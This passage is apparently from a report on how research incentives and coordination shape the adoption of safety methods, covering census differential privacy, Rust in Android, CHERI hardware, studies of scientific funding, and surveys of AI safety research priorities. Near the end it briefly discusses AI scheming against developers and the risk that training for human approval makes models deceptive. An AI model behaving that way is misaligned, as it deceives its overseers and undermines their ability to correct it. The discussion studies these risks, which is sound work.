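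The 2020 Census was much harder. Federal law forbids the Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a person's answers, and with enough published tables and computing power, an outsider can reconstruct individual records. In 2017 the Bureau announced that it would use differential privacy to prevent this. Few of its staff understood the method, and no ready-made software suited a census. Testing needed at least a thousand times the computing power of the 2010 Census. Staff also had to find every use of the confidential data, because each published result had to go through the new system. OnTheMap had been poor preparation because the Bureau had designed it with modern privacy protection from the start, whereas the census dates from 1790 and many of its users expected the detailed data they had always had.

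Garfinkel and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Bureau, think the project was completed because of the Bureau's long commitment to confidentiality. But the privacy guarantee could weaken before the method was put into use. For one product, a committee chose an $\varepsilon$ (a higher value means less privacy) that allowed enough accuracy, then tripled it to leave room for later releases. The final value was far higher than the inventors had envisaged.

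Alabama went to court to stop the Bureau from using the new system. According to *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024), the state argued that noise would make it harder to draw electoral districts that protect minority voters. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) reports that, in trial data, the populations of Pennsylvania's 18 congressional districts shifted by at most 2,164 people. The effect on large districts was therefore small, at about 0.3 percent of a district's population, but states have to make congressional districts almost exactly equal.

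In censuses through 2010, the Bureau also altered data by swapping some records between places, but it kept the details secret, and few users knew how this affected their results. With differential privacy, anyone can calculate the error that the noise adds. This transparency worked against the method, because users could see the lost accuracy but not the privacy breaches that the noise prevented.

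The US government reversed course in June 2026, when an order by the Secretary of Commerce, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), banned added noise from all new statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. Statisticians must instead make figures less detailed, for example by rounding them or merging groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the reason was concern that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Columbia Gorge News quotes a critic of the added noise, from a policy group founded by the White House budget director, who wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction".

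Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a letter that six other researchers also signed, calls the order political and argues that merging groups does not protect people. An example adapted from the letter shows why. Two towns each have one brewery and one bottling company, and the agency publishes only these totals of employees:

- 17 at the two firms in the northern town
- 18 at the two firms in the southern town
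- 20 at the two breweries
- 22 at the two firms with public shareholders, which are the northern brewery and the southern bottler

Each total covers two firms, yet anyone can work out that the northern brewery employs $(20+22-18)/2 = 12$ people. The other three numbers follow by subtraction. Adding noise to the totals would prevent an exact answer.

Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who published Dwork's letter on his blog, accepts that noise can give absurd results, such as a few dozen residents on Liberty Island. The ban, however, has delayed data releases. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports that the 2025 results of the Bureau's main annual survey came out about six weeks late, and that the next set had no release date. The method was banned after 18 years of federal use, which shows that adoption may not last.

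### Memory-safe languages in Android

Programs written in C or C++ have to manage memory themselves. Suppose a program sets aside space for a 16-character name and then stores 20 characters. The last four overwrite whatever is next to the name in memory, and an attacker who chooses them carefully may be able to take control of the program. Another common error is using memory after the program has released it for other uses. Programmers call these memory-safety bugs. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory unsafety*, they accounted for over 60 percent of the high-severity vulnerabilities in Android, Google's phone operating system.

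The programming language Rust prevents nearly all of them. Its compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, rejects code that might misuse memory, and the program checks the remaining cases as it runs. Programmers can lift some of the restrictions in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust code. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, paid for much of Rust's early development.

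Google (2024) describes three earlier generations of defence against memory-safety bugs: patching them after discovery, making them harder to exploit, and hunting for them with automated tests. All three are mitigation, and all cost money year after year. Around 2019, Google began writing new Android code in memory-safe languages, mainly because handling the bugs was becoming more expensive and complex. In 2019, memory-safety bugs made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities. A chart in Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) shows the share above 70 percent until 2021 and below it since. It was 24 percent in 2024 and fell below 20 percent in 2025.

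The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell along with their share, so the share didn't fall only because other bugs increased. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019. Google projected 36 for 2024, based on the 27 it had counted by September, which would be an 84 percent drop from 2019. If the counts and shares cover the same reports, other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to 114 over the same period.

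Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google did not have to rewrite it because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. In older code, people have had time to find and fix them. If vulnerabilities last $\lambda$ years on average, the share that remains after $t$ years is

$$e^{-t/\lambda}$$

Google's simulation assumes that vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average. At that rate, if a company had 100 undiscovered vulnerabilities in its C++ code and wrote everything new in Rust, about 37 would remain after two and a half years and 14 after five, even if it rewrote none of the old code. This decline still depends partly on mitigation, because someone has to find and fix the old bugs. Google also suggests that its efforts to make the old code safer may explain why the actual results were better than the simulation.

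Adopting Rust had an unexpected commercial benefit. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and that programmers have to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Google found this out only after it had committed to Rust, so the benefit can't explain the decision, though it may help persuade other companies. The comparison is Google's own, and the difference may partly reflect programmers using Rust for easier tasks.

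The security gain looks too large for that to explain it. Android's Rust code had one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines, or 0.2 per million, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. One case is very little data, but even if Rust's true rate were five times higher, it would still be about 1,000 times lower than the rate for C and C++. Google fixed the vulnerability before release, and an older safeguard in Android's memory system would have stopped attackers from exploiting it.

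By 2025 security agencies were also recommending memory-safe languages, and Google (2025) cites recognition from the American agencies NSA and CISA. Google had started using these languages several years earlier. It controlled enough of Android's code to act without waiting for others, and it stood to save the recurring costs of memory-safety bugs.

### CHERI and the missing first customer

CHERI uses the processor to stop the same class of bugs. An ordinary program finds its data with pointers, which are addresses in memory. CHERI replaces each pointer with a "capability", which also records how much memory the program may use at that address. If the program tries to write 20 characters into a space for 16, the processor blocks the write. Unlike Rust, CHERI can protect programs written in C, though developers have to adapt them.

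The US government funded the early work with tens of millions of dollars over eight years, according to the University of Cambridge's *Is digital security by design possible?*. In 2019 Britain launched its Digital Security by Design programme with £70 million of public money and an expected £117 million from industry. The official evaluation, UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), puts the final industry contribution at over £238 million, with another £30 million from other parts of government. *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025), from the UK technology ministry DSIT, gives lower totals of over £80 million from government and £200 million from industry. Both industry figures are well above the £117 million expected.

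The evaluation also gives the government's explanation for why the market had not produced such a processor. Hardware companies wouldn't build a chip that no software could use, software companies wouldn't write for a chip that didn't exist, and customers didn't ask for one because few knew about the risk. No single company had a commercial reason to solve the problem. In slides about the programme, its director, Goodacre (2024), recalls that industry described a similar market failure in 2018. But UKRI, Britain's public research funder, had asked companies which of their problems a public fund could help solve, so they had some reason to describe one that needed a grant.

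Arm, whose designs are in most mobile phones, used public money to build a prototype called Morello. The plan was for Arm to add CHERI to a standard design that phone makers would then adopt. According to UKRI's evaluation, this is now unlikely in the medium term. The technology works, but adapting the software would take so much effort that nobody will do it unless a major supplier of phones or software asks. The public funding did not create that demand.

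CHERI's supporters then turned to microcontrollers, the small chips in machines and household devices. These run much less software, so there is less to adapt, and one company may control all of it. The chip designer Codasip announced the first commercial implementation in 2023 after a customer showed interest. In May 2025 DSIT offered up to £3 million to companies developing chips and up to £1.5 million for a contractor to find the first customers. A later round provided £21 million. According to Identity Week's *21m backing for technology which stops cyber attackers in their tracks*, £15 million of that will help three organisations turn CHERI hardware into production-ready devices, and most of the rest will pay for software tools. As of 2026, CHERI appears to be moving into small chips with public funding, while its route into phones remains blocked.

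Lack of coordination may be only part of the explanation. A company that writes its new code in Rust already avoids most new memory-safety bugs, and its old code becomes less risky every year. CHERI would still protect that old code, but the additional benefit shrinks, and the company might reasonably decide it doesn't justify new hardware. The evaluation can't show how much each reason matters, because the evaluators had no comparison group and relied largely on documents and interviews, including some with people who ran or received money from the programme.

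### Benefit, cost and coordination

| | Product benefit | Switching cost | Coordination needed | Public or regulatory demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | High: users prefer the answers | Low: more training for an existing model | Almost none | Not needed |
| Differential privacy at companies | Moderate: users accept more data collection | Low for a narrow new feature | Almost none | Public concern about privacy |
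| Differential privacy in the census | Low: less accuracy for small groups | High: old tables and new software | High: many dependent users | Legal duty of confidentiality, then a ban on noise |
| Rust in Android | Moderate: fewer undone changes and faster review | Moderate: only new code changes | Low: Google could begin alone | Endorsed by security agencies |
| CHERI | Low: buyers can't see it | High: new chips and adapted software | High: chip makers, software companies and customers | Grants, but no general requirement |

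The outcomes best match how much coordination each method needed. RLHF, Rust and companies' use of differential privacy all spread where one organisation could start alone and keep enough of the benefit. The census had to get many users to accept differential privacy and did so only under a legal duty, and the government withdrew its support when some of them objected. CHERI needs several industries to act together, and no law requires them to.

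How hard it was to switch depended partly on where the adopter first used the method. Google put Rust into new code, the Census Bureau tried differential privacy in a new product, and CHERI has got furthest in small devices with little old software. A long-run method may therefore have a better chance if its supporters look for uses where nothing has to be replaced. That would help adoption even if investors were no more patient.

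Three of these four methods succeeded, but we can't infer from that how often foundational work reaches use. The four are well known because they worked or attracted a lot of money, and a theory that nobody funded in 2006 would not be on the list. With four factors and so few cases, other explanations would fit as well, such as the wealth of the adopter or the persistence of a few researchers.

AI developers replace their models far more often than phone makers replace a processor design, so they could adopt a better training method in the next model without rewriting the last one. But frequent replacement also removes the advantage Google had with Android's old C++ code, which becomes safer as people fix it. A newly trained model may bring back a fault that developers had removed from its predecessor, and a method that suits today's models may not work on later ones.

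A bigger difference is that some AI failures have no known secure design to prevent them. Dwork and colleagues could state exactly what privacy meant before any agency used their method, and a processor can check whether a memory address is within set limits. CaMeL can limit an agent's actions similarly because its rules concern tools and data. There is no comparable rule a computer can use to check whether a model's advice is honest or whether the model is hiding its aims. Companies can't adopt a method that doesn't exist, so in these cases the shortage must be in research.

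## Causal studies of research incentives in medicine and academic science

Drug companies run fewer trials of treatments that take longer to test, and biologists take more risks when their funder gives them time and tolerates failure. Economists found this by comparing projects or researchers that faced different incentives but were otherwise much alike. AI safety has no well-known study of this kind. Grant totals and publication counts show what people worked on, but not whether different incentives would have changed their choices.

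The studies address separate questions about incentives: whether companies avoid long projects, whether a funder's terms change what researchers do, whether reviewers rate new ideas lower, and how far researchers will shift their work for money. The direction of each effect is more likely to hold for AI than its size.

### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) reports that American regulators had approved eight new lung cancer drugs in the previous five years, all for patients with the most advanced form of the disease. One of them, Avastin, extended survival from 10.3 months to 12.3. Regulators had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer.

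The length of clinical trials may be part of the reason. A drug company usually patents a compound when it discovers it, and the patent lasts 20 years. The company then has to show that the drug works, which for cancer usually means showing that patients live longer. If most patients would live for many years anyway, the trial takes a long time. Two prostate cancer trials reported results in 2011. A biotechnology company funded one, which tested a treatment for cancer that had spread and took three years. The US National Cancer Institute funded the other, which tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread and took 18 years. A company that patented a drug at the start of an 18-year trial would have two years of patent protection left at the end.

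Budish and colleagues calculate how much of a drug's useful life counts for the company. Let $w$ be the number of years from patent to sale and $T$ the length of the patent. Society values a benefit next year at $\delta$ times the same benefit this year. An impatient company multiplies that by a further $\eta$, which is 1 for a company as patient as society. If rivals copy the drug as soon as the patent ends, the company's share is

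$$\frac{1-\delta}{1-\eta\delta}\left(\eta^{w}-\eta^{T}\delta^{T-w}\right)$$

With $\delta = 0.95$, and $\eta = 0.95$ for the impatient company, the formula gives these illustrative values:

| | Three-year wait | 18-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year patent, patient company | 58% | 10% |
| 20-year patent, impatient company | 36% | 4% |
| No copying at any time, impatient company | 44% | 20% |

The patent clock and impatience each penalise the slower drug, and together they leave almost nothing.

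To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients lived.

| Type of cancer or trial | Patients alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (has come back) | Few | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (has spread widely) | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (has spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
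| Localised | About 70% | 6,083 |
| In situ (earliest stage) | Nearly all | 152 |
| Prevention | — | About 500 |

They then divided patients into 201 groups by organ and stage. Groups with five-year survival rates 10 percentage points higher had about 8.7 percent fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken the pattern.

### Explanations other than the wait

Blood cancers can be used to test whether early cancers have fewer trials because patients want new treatments less or because the science is harder. For leukaemia and similar diseases, regulators accept blood-cell counts and related measures as evidence that a drug works. With these substitutes, called surrogate endpoints, a company need not wait to see how long patients live. If weak demand or difficult science explained the shortage of trials, the same shortage should appear in blood cancers, but the number of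 blood cancer trials does not fall as survival rises.

Among patients with poor survival, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. If blood cancers were just easier to study, they should have had more trials at every level of survival.

Even a perfectly patient government would prefer a quick project to a slow one of equal value, so companies' preference for quick projects does not prove that they underinvest in slow ones. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public with private trials. For each 10-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by about 8.6 percent and the number of privately funded trials by about 13 percent. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that had a known sponsor and lasted more than 20 years were publicly funded. The registry gives no sponsor for about half of all trials, but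 this would bias the comparison only if the share of missing sponsors varied with patients' survival.

The history of cancer prevention drugs supports the same conclusion. Regulators had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and each approval relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* says its data contradict the pattern Budish and colleagues found. Companies mainly sponsor trials in breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and in three of these, most patients survive for five years even at stage III. But these cancers are very common, and a large market can make up for a long wait. Budish and colleagues adjusted for market size, and they also found their pattern among stages of the same cancer.

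They estimate that if waits for other cancers had been as short as those for blood cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life, or roughly one year per patient. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval equivalent to about 70,000 to 1.7 million years. It also overstates the harm from companies' incentives, because faster trials would help patients even if every company were willing to wait for long ones.

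### Company horizons without a patent clock

The study by Budish and colleagues is the best evidence that companies neglect research that takes a long time to reach the market, and AI developers face the same choice between a quick fix and a slow project. But the study doesn't show how much of the effect comes from patents and how much from companies' impatience. Only impatience would apply to most AI safety research, which doesn't have to go through years of regulatory trials while a patent runs down.

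In the illustrative table, lengthening the wait from three years to 18 cuts the impatient company's share by about 90 percent with a patent clock and by 54 percent without one. The 54 percent figure assumes that nobody ever copies the company. If rivals could copy a safety method immediately, the company would capture little even with a short wait, and spillovers would matter more than delay.

Budish and colleagues also estimate that cutting the wait by a year raises research by 7 to 23 percent. At that rate, an eight-year project would get 38 to 77 percent less research than a one-year fix, all else being equal. The estimate includes the effect of losing patent time during the wait, and some preference for shorter waits that even a patient government would share, so the distortion in AI is probably smaller.

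The blood-cancer result also complicates the case against measurable work, because a quick measure drew private money into research that would otherwise have taken too long. Similarly, the Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, found that blood pressure and cholesterol predict heart disease, which let companies test heart drugs against those measures instead of waiting for deaths. No single company had much reason to pay for the study, since its rivals would also benefit.

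A trustworthy early sign of progress might do the same for foundational AI safety work. Existing safety benchmarks often don't provide one, because many largely track general capability. A public funder might still get companies to do more long-run research by paying for a better measure than by funding another project.

### Funding that tolerates failure

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of medical research, to support three projects. Its reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammals' cells, would almost certainly fail, and the NIH advised him to drop it. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if he had no results in time. The method worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize.

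In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tested whether more scientists would take such risks if their funder made it safer to do so. They compared standard NIH grants with support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large non-profit research organisation.

| | HHMI | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
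| What the funder selects | People, who may change projects | Projects with defined deliverables |
| After poor results | Lenient first review, and two years of money after a termination | Renewal is hard |
| Feedback | Detailed, from an elite panel and annual meetings | Varies widely in depth and quality |

HHMI followed its stated policy. It dropped 15.5 percent of scientists at the first review and 28 percent of the rest at the second, and only the second decision clearly depended on recent achievements.

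HHMI chooses scientists who are already outstanding, so an ordinary comparison would credit the funding with their talent. Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but relied mainly on the NIH. For each scientist they estimated the probability $p$ of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as sex, career age, type of laboratory, past NIH funding and the number of highly cited papers the scientist had led. They then gave each prize-winner the weight

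$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A prize-winner with an even chance of appointment gets a weight of 1, and one with a 10 percent chance gets 0.11. The weighted group therefore resembles the HHMI group in these respects. Azoulay and colleagues left out 49 scientists who had no good counterpart and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

Judging by the comparison, HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than they otherwise would have, and 97 percent more papers among the most-cited 1 percent in their field. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Talent could explain the extra successes, but it would not normally produce more failures, so the combination suggests that the scientists were taking bigger risks. They also changed topics more, and the subject keywords on their later papers overlapped about 10 percent less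 with those on their earlier ones.

The selection problem remains because the weights can adjust only for recorded characteristics, and an expert panel may recognise that a scientist is about to try something new before it shows in any publication. Scientists whom HHMI had narrowly rejected would have made a better comparison group, but Azoulay and colleagues had no list of them. HHMI also gives generous budgets, and its scientists did not publish more papers per dollar. Because HHMI's support combines length, freedom, feedback and money, the study cannot show that longer grants alone would have the same effect.

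This evidence about the funder's terms makes it more plausible that OpenAI's short fellowship discourages risky projects and that Resolution's looser terms encourage them. However, Azoulay and colleagues measured exploration, which would include an unusual new filter for prompt injection as much as a new theory.

The right length for a grant may also be shorter in AI. The HHMI group's output exceeded the comparison group's only after four or five years, in a field where scientists work with living cells and animals. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers could test a training method in half an hour, so a team experimenting on small models might fail many times and still succeed within a year. A mathematician working on a proof gains less from fast experiments, unless AI also speeds up theory, as Resolution hopes. The HHMI results come from exceptional scientists with a record of independent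 work, so they are better evidence about funding established researchers than about training newcomers.

### How reviewers treat new ideas

Capecchi's reviewers were wrong about one project, which does not show that reviewers are usually too cautious. Azoulay and colleagues offer a little more evidence. HHMI scientists could still apply for NIH grants, and NIH reviewers scored their applications worse than the comparison group's, although the HHMI scientists were producing more highly cited work. The reviewers may have disliked risky proposals, or the scientists may have put less effort into applications they no longer needed.

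For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned reviewers to medical proposals, which gave them 2,130 pairs of reviewer and proposal. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own expertise.

Random assignment makes the second result convincing, because harsh reviewers were no more likely than lenient ones to receive proposals from their own field. It is weaker support for the first result, because novelty can't be assigned at random and the novel proposals may have been weaker in ways that the reviewers noticed.

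If reviewers of AI safety proposals behave the same way, a theorist with a new idea would be at a disadvantage, and so would an engineer with a new kind of safeguard. A proposal that extends established theory might do well. Panels of specialists could even hurt foundational work, since theorists might judge theory more harshly than outsiders would. The size of any penalty would also depend on the scoring rules, and the Alignment Project's credit for innovation may offset some of it.

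### The price of a change of topic

The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for work on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invites scientists to apply. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) describes using these competitions to estimate what it costs to change a scientist's research direction.

Myers compared potential applicants' past publications with the topic of each grant competition, then looked at who applied and how much money was on offer. If a scientist doesn't apply for a large grant on an unfamiliar topic but applies for a smaller one close to their current work, the difference in funding indicates how much money it would take to get them to change topics. Myers estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million before changing their work by 30 percent, more than any of the NIH's common grants provide. An earlier draft,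 whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), measured the change differently and estimated that a qualitatively small shift would take an extra $1 million a year.

Familiarity with a topic matters much more than money in decisions about whether to apply. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity to the topic affected applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

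Myers also studied how winning a targeted grant affected scientists, by comparing those whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers and moved closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded within four to five years. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), he reports that the additional cost of targeted funding may still be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants.

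In AI safety, high switching costs would discourage moves both into and out of foundational research. A researcher who has spent ten years on robustness benchmarks will not become a learning theorist for a modest grant, and a theorist will not easily move to filters, even if filters attract more money. If the costs are as high as in medicine, incentives may do little to move established researchers from foundational work to mitigation. They would have more influence on students and newcomers who have not yet specialised, so the terms of fellowships are more important than one would expect from their budgets.

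Changing topics probably costs less in AI, where it seldom requires new laboratory equipment or animals. The Alignment Project's average award is roughly a seventh of Myers's $4 million, yet the project had far more applicants than it could fund. But many applicants may have proposed something close to what they already did, as Bei Jiang probably did with statistical work on rare failures. A funder who wants more foundational work could look for mathematicians and statisticians who can contribute by building on their existing research.

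Myers's result on fading is less encouraging for short programmes, because a researcher who enters alignment on a one-year grant may return to their old subject when the money ends.

### Races to publish first

Besides money, scientists want to be the first to publish a result, since whoever does gets most of the credit. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), studied how this race affects structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The field stores its results in a public database with objective measures of each structure's quality.

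Hill and Stein found that the molecular structures with the most scientific promise attracted the most competition, and that researchers finished them faster and at lower quality. The promising molecules might also have been harder to study, which could lower quality even without competition. To allow for this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The link between promise and low quality was weaker in that group, which suggests that fear of being beaten to publication caused at least part of the difference in quality.

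The study supports the last step in the argument, that researchers change how they work in response to career rewards. It is weaker evidence about which subjects they choose, because researchers rushed the promising structures but did not neglect them. In AI, a team can release a paper within days of finishing it, so rivals may have even more reason to hurry. The pressure is probably strongest where many groups can run the same experiment on the same public model, as with jailbreaks and new benchmarks. Agent foundations has few researchers, so a theorist there may face little risk that someone else will publish the same proof first. In crowded areas such as interpretability, long projects are riskier because they give other groups more time to publish first. Safety research lacks a quality measure as objective as the one in structural biology, so rushed work would be harder to detect.

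### Testing incentives in AI safety directly

A funder could run the missing experiment by selecting AI safety researchers and then deciding by lot whether each gets one year with fixed milestones or five years with light reporting. The funder would have to tell researchers their terms before they chose a topic, so that the terms could influence the choice. Specialists who did not know which terms each researcher had received could then classify the projects as mitigation or foundational work. UKRI's Metascience Unit, set up in 2024, already runs experiments on what works in science funding, according to IFP, an American think tank.

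The experiment could produce results before the research succeeds, because it measures what people choose to study. But it would need many grants. Suppose 50 researchers receive short grants and 50 receive long ones, and half of those with short grants choose foundational work. About 77 percent of those with long grants would have to choose it for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A programme with 60 grants, the size of the Alignment Project's first round, could reliably detect only a larger effect.

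## How safety researchers explain the pattern

In a 2025 survey, experts rated forecasts and tests of dangerous abilities as the most promising AI safety research, and the mathematical theory of how neural networks learn as the least promising. Some researchers blame these preferences on incentives that reward work on visible problems, while others think theory has made too little progress to deserve more support. AI agents that do research may change this dispute, because they can already work cheaply on any fault that can be scored.

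### What experts rate as promising

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas, and 53 (about 10 percent) responded. Respondents rated an average of about five areas each, all ones they knew well, by scoring their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The statement for importance was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The statement for tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings by the product of their two average scores.

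| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Tests for abilities useful in weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| 12 | Understanding how language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3 |
| 32 | Debate between AI systems | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
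| 45 | Verifiable and robust system designs | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| 51 | Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| 69 | Training on an AI's judgements in place of people's | 3.10 | 2.80 | 10 |
| 76 | How training finds its solutions (optimisation theory) | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3 |

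Evaluation ranked high, but mitigation as a whole did not. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are among the most near-term and visible kinds of safety work, ranked only two places above decision theory, a part of agent foundations.

The tractability question's two-year horizon disadvantages long projects, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, and so does its use of the word "measurable". But the question explains less of theory's low ranking than one might expect. Decision theory scored half a point lower for tractability than for importance, the same drop as jailbreak defences. Four areas of deep-learning theory scored between 2.00 and 2.67 for importance alone, so their raters doubted that even success would prevent many severe harms.

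Only three people rated each of those four areas, so one person's rating can change an area's rank a lot. If one of the three had given the top-ranked area a 3 for importance instead of a 5, it would have dropped to sixth. Respondents disagreed most about verifiable and robust designs, the area closest to secure by design, so its average doesn't show that some strongly supported it and others strongly doubted it.

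The survey left out many people and subjects. O'Brien and colleagues excluded policy and social research by design and found most of their experts through the papers that defined the 105 areas. Another 29 areas dropped out because too few people rated them, including every area of privacy, fairness and accountability. About half of the respondents who described their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government. The experts answered between December 2024 and March 2025, before the break-ins of 2026.

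Respondents thought some areas were important but too hard to tackle with $10 million in two years. Most of these were in security engineering, such as controlling access to models and protecting their supply chains, and a few were attempts to understand models deeply. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for the security work. Their argument for longer programmes therefore supports building better infrastructure more than it supports theoretical research.

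In a survey, attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, could choose up to three of 14 fields that they thought needed significantly more resources. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth. Advocacy and policy came first. The attendees also broadly agreed that the field lacked talented people more than money. The published results cover 59 people who agreed to share their answers, and they don't include a response rate.

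One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, and that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one. The question also treated technical research as a single field, so a vote for advocacy is not evidence of how to divide research money between filters and theory.

AE Studio's 2024 *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* gives theorists slightly more support. The alignment researchers surveyed did not think their field was on track to solve alignment, and AE Studio concluded that people should pursue more neglected approaches. AE Studio does such work itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The researchers also accurately predicted their colleagues' opinions of different approaches, so people are unlikely to be avoiding neglected approaches out of a mistaken belief that nobody else values them.

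Given these surveys, funders may spend little on theory because they take the advice of experts who sincerely think it is unpromising, rather than because they are impatient. But those experts formed their opinions in a field where jobs, grants and publications had already gone to certain subjects. A survey of the people who stayed cannot show whether expert opinion led to this pattern or resulted from it.

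### Wei Dai's argument about legible problems

In November 2025 Wei Dai gave a reason to worry about successful work on visible safety problems. Company leaders and policymakers will hesitate to release a system while problems that are legible to them remain open, but leaders may release it without knowing that more obscure or easily overlooked problems are unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to delay release, which leaves less time to solve the obscure ones.

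Suppose a company will release a very powerful system as soon as it has solved the legible problems, which will take six years. An illegible problem will take five years to solve, so the release will be safe. If additional mitigation solves the legible problems in four years instead, the company will release the system before the illegible problem is solved.

Dai concludes that, for someone mainly concerned with threats to humanity's survival, work on highly legible problems has little value and may do harm. Making an illegible problem legible could be almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution. He also expects researchers and funders to overlook the same problems leaders do.

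Many of the replies disputed the premise that leaders wait. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to release a system even if researchers had clearly shown that it had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company in the example would release its system after three years regardless, more mitigation would only reduce the faults in the released system, not bring the date forward.

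Companies' behaviour supports both sides. OpenAI held back its next Astra model, which shows that a legible problem can delay a release. Several developers added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. If those safeguards made their releases acceptable, mitigation brought the releases forward, as Dai's argument predicts. But Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which suggests that competition can outweigh an open problem. None of these cases shows that a release left too little time to solve an illegible problem, which is the most important part of the argument and the hardest to observe.

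Another reply is that illegible problems tend to become legible. Scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, was for years a speculative worry. The experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey ranked tests for deception and scheming third, and OpenAI now pays an outside organisation to look for scheming. Dai agrees that some of the problems he has tried to publicise have become clearer to others. His argument implies that research on a problem can go from valuable to harmful once enough people understand it. Dai accepts this and advises researchers to move on at that point, but at least one commenter disagreed that the work becomes harmful.

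Dai himself described a reply, based on Paul Christiano's views, that some illegible problems have legible ones as prerequisites. On this view, researchers may need to learn to align today's models before they can work out how to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and RLHF gave them that practice. Dai would ask whether there are other, less legible problems that are safer and more useful to work on.

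One commenter was suspicious of any argument against solving a real problem because other people will respond badly, but worried that progress on legible problems can directly make illegible ones worse. The commenter's example was RLHF. Bengio and colleagues warn that training for human approval can make models deceptive, which is one way this could happen. A company's product could then look safer in every test its customers can understand while its hidden faults grow.

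The evidence is mixed on Dai's expectation that funders overlook illegible problems. Very few conference papers are about agent foundations, as he would predict. But Coefficient Giving's very large grant to Resolution shows that at least one funder could see the value of theory, though Dai did not mainly have in mind a single funder that employs specialists.

### Safety work that companies would do anyway

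A related argument appeared in September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to this argument, a developer doing safety work for commercial reasons spends until its product fails rarely enough to keep customers and avoid scandal. If a charity pays for some of that work, the developer can reach that point with less of its own money, just as the travel agencies in Tsoy's model do less safety training when their provider does more.

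How much this effect matters depends on how much companies cut back. If a developer cuts its own spending by 90p for every pound outside funders spend on mitigation, that pound adds only 10p of safety work. A pound spent on research the developer would never have funded adds a full pound of work, so a donor should prefer such research even if it does only a fifth as much good per pound spent.

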